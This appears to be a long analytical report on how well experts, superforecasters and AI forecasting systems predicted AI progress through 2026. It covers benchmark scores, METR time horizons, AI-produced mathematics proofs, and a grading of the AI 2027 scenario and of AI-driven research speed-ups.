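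One reader pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five when the experts expected about two. By a standard formula, five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate between 12% and 62%. But Todd, who is on the panel, gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, so luck probably explains little of the experts' error.

Todd blames some of his low forecasts on misunderstanding how scores rise. At the bottom of an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Experts expected the rise from 14% to 33% to take four years. If the benchmark had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, that rise would take about five points on Epoch's index, or less than five months at the recent pace.

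The panel made a similar error about METR's 80% time horizon in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives these medians:

| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
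| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the growth the experts expected by the end of December had happened within three weeks of the survey opening. METR's tests take a long time, so many panelists were probably forecasting what an existing model could already do. Similarly, Japanese experts gave a date for cloning livestock when Dolly had already been born.

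Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December means doubling about every seven months. That was METR's original trend, and METR had reported signs of a faster one more than a year earlier. The experts' longer-term forecast was even slower, with a median of 2030 for reaching eight hours, whereas doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours would get there by about September 2027. Some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but the median forecast would be years too late if the pace of the previous two years continued.

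Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in most of Todd's other comparisons. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Panelists were more accurate about the wider economy, where most expected no large effect on growth or employment by now. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, so his account can't replace a full set of scores, but the same error on a coding benchmark, time horizons and revenue is hard to dismiss.

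He also finds that leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well. Some leaders were further off than that. Elon Musk, for example, wrote in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Still, officials who ignored the companies because the companies had something to sell would have been less accurate than officials who allowed for some delay.

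### How much the panelists changed their minds

In Wave 1, held in the summer of 2025, panelists forecast AI's effect on society by 2040 using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The institute repeated the question in Wave 8, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

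| Group | Average in Wave 1 | Average in Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Almost three-quarters of participants moved by one level or less, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. Over the same period, METR's 50% time horizon for the best models grew more than fivefold. Because the question is about social effects in 2040, small revisions could be reasonable for someone who had already expected rapid progress, but these panelists as a group had not.

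The superforecasters changed their forecasts twice as much as the experts did, and on some questions they now expect faster progress than the experts do. In Wave 8, they expected the panel to agree by 2047 that artificial general intelligence exists, if it ever does, while experts said 2050. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Superforecasters were the more sceptical group in 2022, but that may not last.

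### AI-driven research and the latest waves

The most consequential trend break would be AI speeding up AI research. In a pilot study, METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. The median forecasts rose to 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters when METR asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. Success on day-long research tasks would have changed their forecasts little, because many already expected it by 2027.

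Fifteen months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project calculate that AI itself contributes a speed-up of about 1.7 times (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They call this very unexpected, although they were already among those who expected the fastest progress.

This is still less than the threefold speed-up in the pilot, and it concerns a single company. But it happened while models were still failing at open-ended work such as designing useful AI tests. An institution that began preparing for faster progress only after AI beat people at month-long open-ended projects would have started too late.

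The panel's latest waves ask what would happen under different rates of progress. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI can compress years of research into days or weeks and outcompete any human software engineer. In the slow one, it is a capable assistant. Some of the median expert's forecasts for Wave 9 (May and June 2026) and Wave 10 (June and July) were:

| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
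|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The first two rows come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and the third from *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, both by the Forecasting Research Institute. These are the conditional forecasts that Sarma and colleagues wanted. A cybersecurity agency could use the second row to plan spending for both scenarios. Only one of the two columns can be scored in 2031, because the other scenario will not have happened.

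Wave 9 also shows how much depends on a question's exact wording. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, although an official who wanted to know whether governments would soon intervene would surely have counted it.

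### The disputed question about rapid progress

To use the conditional forecasts, an official needs to know how likely rapid progress is. The institute's first results seemed to provide this probability, with the average expert giving the rapid scenario a 23% chance by 2030 and the slow one 28%.

The experts had answered a different question. The survey asked what percentage of the panel, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the difference, and the blogger titotal worked through its consequences. Panelists could have understood the question in at least three ways, and an expert who thought rapid progress had a 23% chance should have answered each differently:

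| What the expert took the question to be | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 36%, if the chance is 90% after rapid progress and 20% otherwise |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 30%, if 80% would choose it after rapid progress and 15% otherwise |

The second row is titotal's example (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36). The third row uses invented shares, and its answer is an average of the two because the institute scores this question by squared error. The confusion could matter considerably. If experts understood the question perfectly and assumed those shares, working backwards from an average answer of 23% would imply only about a 12% chance of rapid progress.

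Nobody knows how many respondents understood the question. It ran to more than three pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster has admitted to misreading it. The institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, which now say the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate, but it doesn't show what the experts themselves believed about the scenario.

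The institute chose the odd wording because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas a vote of the panel gives a definite result to score against. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, also argued that the error did not affect the report's five main findings. Both points are fair, but most readers wanted to know the direct probability. As a simple remedy, titotal suggests asking for it and adding a separate question that can be scored.

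Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario is too ambitious. It includes robots in some homes that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, and panelists who expected less had no option to choose. This criticism also applies to the later waves, whose "slow progress" forecasts still include a good deal of AI progress. Since the panel's measurable errors have mostly come from predicting too little progress, the missing option probably matters less than the confusion over what the 23% means.

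### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete with the people on these panels. A typical system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, has several models make forecasts and combines the results. In its review of the field, Metaculus estimated that good software of this kind improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench. Half of its questions come from data series, such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In October 2025 superforecasters still led, with a Brier score of 0.081 (lower is better) against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger.

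The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the institute could not statistically distinguish several AI systems' scores from the superforecasters'. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked slightly above the superforecasters on the market questions, which the institute considers the better test of judgement. The gap had clearly shrunk, although the lack of a detectable difference does not prove that the systems forecast equally well.

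The panel also expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline later than the trend suggested. In early 2026 the median superforecaster thought this would happen by 2028, and the median expert said 2030. A simple extrapolation of the institute's own October 2025 results gave November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

Metaculus runs its own contest between a team of the best bots and a team of its professional forecasters. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals won. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the full series:

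| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last two differences could easily be due to chance. The trend in the first four scores suggested that the bots would fall further behind. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still each beat every individual bot.

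Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the claim of parity. Its essay *Not So Fast* makes three main objections:

- The human scores come from July 2024, and the institute uses statistical adjustments to compare them with AI forecasts on newer questions.
- The superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to their usual method.
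- AI systems may be copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

The company has a commercial interest, but its first two objections are sound. The institute acknowledges the age of the baseline and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. However, the human baseline is the median of many superforecasters, which is usually harder to beat than any one of them.

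The copying objection applies to people too. Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecaster median, had reliably beaten the market price they were given. We can therefore learn little from the market questions about how well anyone would forecast without a price to look at. Officials are most likely to need a forecast of a new AI ability before anyone has opened a market on it.

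Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not improve on it. A week before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market's implied probability was in the low 90s and the AI's forecast was slightly below 90%. The cut happened, but the difference in Brier score on that question was only about 0.01, so the example shows a difference in method more than a large difference in accuracy.

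### Whether the skill carries over to breaks in trend

Human superforecasters earned their reputation on elections, wars and diplomacy, but in 2022 they were less accurate than experts on the AI questions that mattered most. Alexander argues in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI systems have likewise proved themselves on short-term questions but not on long-term or very unusual events. He asked two of them how likely a US-China treaty to slow down AI was, if enforced by checks on data centres. They gave it 1% and 2.2%, but he didn't trust these estimates because the question was so unlike the ones on which the systems had been tested.

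AI forecasters may share the superforecasters' weakness because they rely on similar methods. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a human forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, thinks AI forecasters' great advantage is that they can base almost every part of a forecast on detailed analysis and how often similar things have happened. This helps them forecast an election in a country with a long record of elections. But a new training method has few close precedents, and most such methods change little, so a forecaster who follows past frequencies will usually be right but will fail to predict the important one.

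There are also reasons to expect AI systems to do better than people did in 2022. They can read about the earlier underestimates, and they are cheap and fast enough to consult constantly. One forecast cost Alexander $8 and took five minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard of catastrophic risk estimates, which the institute updates using a group of leading models. An agency could do the same for AI capabilities and ask the models for new forecasts on the day a company announces a new training method, instead of waiting for the next monthly survey.

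In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander treats the accuracy of these systems on less traditional questions, including conditional ones, as an open problem. For AI progress, a researcher could start testing this now by recording the systems' forecasts of benchmark scores before each major release, along with a simple trend extrapolation. The informative releases would be those that score far above the trend, and there may be only one or two a year.

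## The mathematics results of 2026 and who expected them

AI first solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics in September 2026. Several groups had already forecast when this would happen or how likely it was. Their forecasts are the clearest test yet of whether anyone can anticipate a sudden gain in AI capability, because a computer can check a proof, which leaves little room to dispute the result.

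### What AI solved, and when

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million each for solutions to seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved one by the time OpenAI announced a solution to a second on 8 September 2026. The second problem asks whether a smooth flow that follows the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that it can, at least when a smooth force acts on the fluid. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the company launched the first agents. Another model then took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

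On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems and that it counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved. One paper made substantial progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spaced. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that day. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations unless P equals NP, which is still an open question. On 26 October OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

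On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, puts its length at 17 million lines of Lean, likely more Lean than people had ever written. Two organisations that support Lean and its library endorsed the proof the next day, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

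*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were solved in the six months to early December. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

### What forecasters had expected

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked about the Millennium problems between 18 August and 15 September 2025, a year before the Navier–Stokes proof. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the answers of 277 experts. Todd reports the result of a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. He also gives his own forecasts as a member of the panel, including some on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of expert-level problems with known answers.

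| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem like a Millennium problem in about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Panel experts, 2025 | AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium problem: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |
| Todd, 2025 | The same event: 7% by December 2027 | September 2026 |
| Todd, 2025 | FrontierMath score: 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |

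Superforecasters and the public gave about the same probabilities as the experts, but the experts disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter at 10% or less.

The median expert's figures look less like a judgement about AI once they are set beside the historical record. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) found that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that about half are still open a century after someone proposes them. Six Millennium problems remained in 2025, so a rough estimate is:

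chance that someone solves at least one = 1 − 2^(−6 × years ÷ 100)

| By the end of | Anyone solves one, at the historical rate | AI solves or helps to solve one, median expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9% | 10% |
| 2030 | 20% | 20% |
| 2040 | 47% | 60% |

The half-life is uncertain, but one solution in 25 years gives nearly the same numbers. Few experts are likely to have done this calculation, and the match may be a coincidence. Still, their forecasts for 2027 and 2030 were about right for a world in which mathematics continued at its old pace and AI shared the credit for every solution.

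Forecasters also underestimated how fast models would improve on FrontierMath. Twenty-three percent of the panel's experts predicted that models would saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030. The best model solved 40% of the problems at the end of 2025, and the best model in September 2026 solved about 94%. Measured in log-odds, which rise in a straight line when capability does, models improved about four times as fast as Todd's two forecasts implied, and he was more optimistic than most.

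### The reasons on each side

The experts who gave low probabilities relied heavily on base rates. Only one problem had been solved in 25 years, so they saw no reason to expect another soon. Base rates are normally a sound starting point for a forecast, but this one reflected how fast human specialists work. It was a poor guide to a system that could attempt 4,000 problems, with an average cost per result that Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated at $100 to $1,000.

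They also argued that Millennium problems need new concepts, while AI only applies known techniques and gets results that a top mathematician would find easy. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that the first claim was reasonable. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians based in Spain. They built a breakdown by stacking infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow, but the combined force on the fluid was too irregular to satisfy the prize's conditions. The agents completed the proof by making that force smooth.

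In October's step towards the Riemann hypothesis, AI extended a known technique, but the result was not easy. The paper reporting it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, yet one mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) had thought of such a step as "complete science fiction". The Unique Games proof seems to be more original, since Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told Aaronson's readers that it invents a completely new construction. The sceptics probably overestimated how often a famous problem needs a new idea rather than an enormous amount of skilled work on an old one.

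Experts on the other side pointed to AI's gold-medal results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A mathematician on the panel replied that a gifted teenager can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known methods, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Millennium problems are indeed much harder, and the models of July 2025 were nowhere near solving one. But only 14 months separated the two achievements, so the difference in difficulty was a poor guide to how long the advance would take.

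Many of the optimists also cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company, working with mathematicians, had nearly cracked one of the seven Millennium problems and expected to finish in 12 to 18 months. It later emerged that he meant Navier–Stokes. Sceptics mostly ignored this or dismissed it as corporate talk, and one cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems. The DeepMind remark was about the right problem and its timing was off by about two months, although a rival, OpenAI, solved it first. Taking the remark seriously was better than ignoring it, but its timing was close partly by luck, because OpenAI started its effort after hearing a rumour that someone else had solved two Millennium problems.

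The argument that held up best was that computers can check mathematics. A proof checker can signal to a model that its proof is correct even when no human knows the answer, and it lets a company sort good attempts from bad without having a specialist read them all. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the October results. Some optimists had expected AI to help through numerical exploration, the usual approach to Navier–Stokes, but the successful proof built on the pair's pen-and-paper method.

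### Who expected it

Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". The quarter of panel experts who gave at least an even chance by 2030 also deserve some credit, though they were not forecasting 2026 in particular. The essay *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* argued that AI could plausibly transform mathematics while most other work changed little, which is close to what happened, though its author found the idea "completely wild" when spelled out.

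Warnings became more specific as the results approached. Some time after the end of 2025, Epoch AI launched a benchmark of unsolved problems. On its *FrontierMath* page on open problems, it predicted that AI would probably soon solve problems that no human had, based on the speed of recent progress and a few minor problems that AI had already solved. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. On 1 August the company published ten results on problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade, at a claimed cost of less than $2,000 each, according to Willison (2026). By then one mathematician at the field's main congress felt "quite confident" that AI would very shortly outperform professionals, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

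Even OpenAI did not expect the Navier–Stokes result. Its researchers set their new model to work on all six remaining Millennium problems at the start of September. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes one of them, Noam Brown, as saying afterwards, "We didn't expect it to solve any." The company had started training the model only on 28 August, and the agents finished the proof on 5 September. A government with full access to OpenAI's internal tests could therefore have had at most 11 days' notice of the new model before the announcement, and about three days' notice of the proof.

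No official foresight body is known to have warned specifically of the 2026 mathematics results, though a thorough search of their reports might find such a warning. Japan's 2025 Delphi survey came fairly close with its topics on AI that outperforms specialists and tests its own hypotheses. The panel's probabilities, published on 10 November 2025, ten months before the proof, were probably the most useful public warning available to an official.

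### A break in the trend or a threshold

The case for a break rests mainly on the model that OpenAI began training in late August. The company describes a "step change" in the model's performance, and earlier attempts at the Millennium problems had failed. But OpenAI also spent far more on computing when it used the new model. One of its researchers told Quanta Magazine that the computing had cost several million dollars, at least a thousand times the claimed cost of each August result. Nobody outside the company can tell how far the older model would have got with the same budget.

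The October results look more like a threshold. In August a writer for Understanding AI guessed that AI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures OpenAI had tried. At that rate, 4,000 attempts would produce 40 to 200 solutions. OpenAI claims about 234 full solutions, or 6%. Anyone who believed the August guess and knew how many problems OpenAI would try should have been only mildly surprised by the number of solutions, although the difficulty of the best results would still have been a shock.

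Claude Fable 5.2, the record-holder on Epoch's general index in November, was only about six months ahead of the trend. Yet solving 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems would have taken more than 33 years at the average pace of 1992 to 2025. A modest lead in general capability can produce that many solutions if many problems lie just beyond what earlier models could do. The most likely explanation is that models crossed a threshold on a trend that was steeper than most forecasters assumed, and that a real step up in capability in late August brought the hardest results forward.

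The low success rate in August was a useful warning. A model that fails 95% of the time is already productive when an attempt costs a few thousand dollars at most and a computer can check the answer. An official who looked only at the failure rate would have concluded that AI was not ready.

### A low probability or a mistaken one

The Navier–Stokes proof alone does not show that the median expert was wrong. It favours an expert who gave a 50% chance by 2030 over one who gave 20%, but only by a factor of 2.5. The Riemann proof adds less evidence than an independent result would, because an AI that can solve one Millennium problem is much more likely to solve another. Todd calls his own 7% forecast "woefully off", which is too harsh if the number is judged alone.

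His reasons are easier to fault. He expected slower progress on FrontierMath and a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and he was wrong about both. The first error was measurable within months, since the score at the end of 2025 had already passed his forecast for the end of 2026. The panel made the same kind of error about programming and time horizons. Together, these errors are much better evidence that 10% was too low than the proof is.

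The researchers' median date of 2054 still left room for an early success. If they had thought the chance was the same every year, they would have given AI about a 4% chance of succeeding by September 2026. An official who treated the median as the earliest date worth planning for would have made the more serious error.

Some of the panel's low forecasts reflected how long the Clay Institute takes to award a prize. The institute waits at least two years after publication, and its only award so far took more than seven. Many experts thought this made an award by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, whatever AI could do. An expert who reasoned this way could have given 2% for 2027 while expecting a proof in 2026, and an official reading the published median could not have distinguished that expert from one who thought AI would fail.

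## The AI 2027 scenario, graded against events

Expert panels mostly expected too little of AI. The best-known forecast that expected too much is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit. In it, AI outperforms people at every kind of mental work by the end of 2027. Unlike most scenarios, it contains enough dates and numbers to be scored, and its authors have been grading it against events since February 2026.

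### How the authors wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, who once worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it to make it more engaging. Kokotajlo had written a shorter scenario in 2021 that correctly anticipated American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting platform.

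According to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, its authors wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes the exercises as four-hour sessions in which eight to 14 people play out the arrival of advanced AI. The sessions start at April 2027 in the story because the authors consider that the last point at which the story is close to a robust prediction.

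The title has misled many readers. 2027 was the authors' single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland's median for an AI that could outdo the best engineers at any coding task was 2030. The details of the plot are even less likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland gives perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that the AI would have the particular goal it has in the story.

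### AI that speeds up AI research

AI 2027 follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its own models to do AI research. The scenario measures the effect with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI. The multiplier excludes gains from buying more computing power.

| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Multiplier |
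|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Solve well-specified coding problems under close management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Almost match the best engineers at designing and running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Outdo the best human coder, and much faster | 4 to 5 |
| August 2027 | Do the job of the best AI researcher, and much faster | 25 |
| November 2027 | Do AI research vastly better than any person | 250 |
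| December 2027 | Outdo people at every mental task | 2,000 |

The later multipliers come from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long human researchers would need for each step with a fixed supply of chips, then how much AI would shorten that time. The step from August to November 2027 would take people about 19 years, so finishing it in three months requires research to run about 76 times as fast on average. The 80% interval for the 19-year estimate is 2.3 to 380 years, which makes the November date little more than an illustration.

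In the March 2027 row, coding has become about 100 times faster, but research as a whole runs only four or five times as fast because people still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. The critical essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* is named after the computing rule that the parts of a job that stay slow limit the speed of the whole. If coding takes up 80% of a project, making it 100 times faster makes the project 4.8 times as fast. If coding takes up half, the project goes only about twice as fast. The essay also objects that the human time estimates rely on educated guesswork, and Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that they relied substantially on intuition.

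### What could stall the feedback loop

The most careful recent account of this mechanism comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September paper whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The loop has three steps:

1. AI takes over more research tasks, which gives a company the equivalent of a larger and faster research staff.
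2. That staff finds ways to get more out of the same chips, such as more efficient training.
3. The company uses these improvements to build better models and run more copies of them, which enlarges the staff again.

Because the loop needs no new chip factories, each cycle could be quick. The main obstacle is diminishing returns, since each discovery tends to be harder than the last. Chan and colleagues express the balance as a number, r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the staff grows fast enough to keep ahead of the rising difficulty, and slows down if r is below 1, even after AI has taken over all the research.

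The best available estimates of r, from three areas of AI research, are between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues use the average to calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is more than ten times as fast after about 17 months. But the 90% intervals for two of the three areas extend well below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. If r were 0.8, each doubling in the same model could take about 15% longer than the last, and there would be no explosion. The estimates may also be too high because companies were rapidly adding computing power during the period they cover, and some apparent software improvements may have worked only because of the extra chips.

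Computing power is the next obstacle. Researchers have to test their ideas, and the loop might take off on software alone if small tests are a good guide to large models, but not if useful tests must grow in step with the largest training runs. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle this. Training time is another obstacle. A large run can take three months or more however clever the staff, though companies can also improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch. The remaining obstacles are tasks that AI still cannot do and fields such as biology, where models have to learn from slow physical experiments.

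All the calculations about r assume that AI does all the research, which is still some way off. AI's share of the code that Anthropic approves rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But in August 2026, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains are not yet large enough for the loop to sustain itself, but are probably getting close.

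### How the authors grade the scenario

The authors grade the scenario by its pace of progress. A pace of 0.65 means that events are moving at 65% of the scenario's speed. For a single milestone, the idea comes down to a simple division:

pace = months the scenario allowed ÷ months it actually took

When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion. In the scenario, AI companies reach valuations of $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI took six months to reach that figure, in October, so the actual pace on this measure was 0.33 times the scenario's (2 ÷ 6).

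The scenario forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model at about that time scored 74.5%, and none had reached 85% by the end of the year. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion, and the gap then grew much larger. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

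In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) combined all the measures in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and got about 65%. They revised this to about 75% in July as more data came in. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the figure at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method.

Part of that rise may come from changes in the grading. For the August figure, the authors dropped their old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the big miss on SWE-bench. The score also depends on how the predictions are averaged. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. To their credit, the authors used the method with the lower result for their headline. The grade for time horizons depends on which forecast they are compared with. They were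 growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the authors had published, which contained an error.

In the AI 2027 scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would take 49 months, until about May 2029, and at 75%, about 43 months, until late 2028. These dates are rough because they assume a constant pace, which is odd for a story about acceleration. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so in February they moved the end point to mid-2030.

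The scenario's qualitative predictions have had mixed results. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judges the section on early 2026, called "Coding Automation", to be very accurate. The section on mid-2026 was mostly wrong, because it has China merging its AI companies' research under state direction, and there is no sign that this has happened. It also has the leading company secure against top criminal hackers and disloyal staff by then. The update judges that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reached that standard. The largest numerical error was about public concern, which hardly changed in the survey chosen to measure it.

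### The first evidence on the feedback loop

A grade of 65% or even 90% is little evidence of whether AI can speed up its own development. AI 2027 extended existing trends to the end of 2026 and predicted that AI-driven research would sharply accelerate them only in 2027. The grades so far mostly measure how accurately it extended those trends.

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 was the first substantial evidence on the loop itself. Lifland and colleagues attribute a speed-up of about 1.7 times to AI, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

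To double the overall rate of progress, researchers' own work has to speed up by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Extra computing power also improves models, so algorithms alone would have to improve two to three times as fast. If experiments matter about as much as researchers' work, that work has to speed up by the square of this, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. However, a METR study cited by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead found that AI made work only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Models have also improved since then, but the gap is a good reason not to rely on people's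 own estimates.

The project's forecasts have moved substantially, first later and then earlier. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's April model had. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August 2026 his median was November 2027, while Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland still gave a 10% chance that coding would not be fully automated until after October 2070.

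The latest update, dated 10 November 2026, unanimously forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed things down. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

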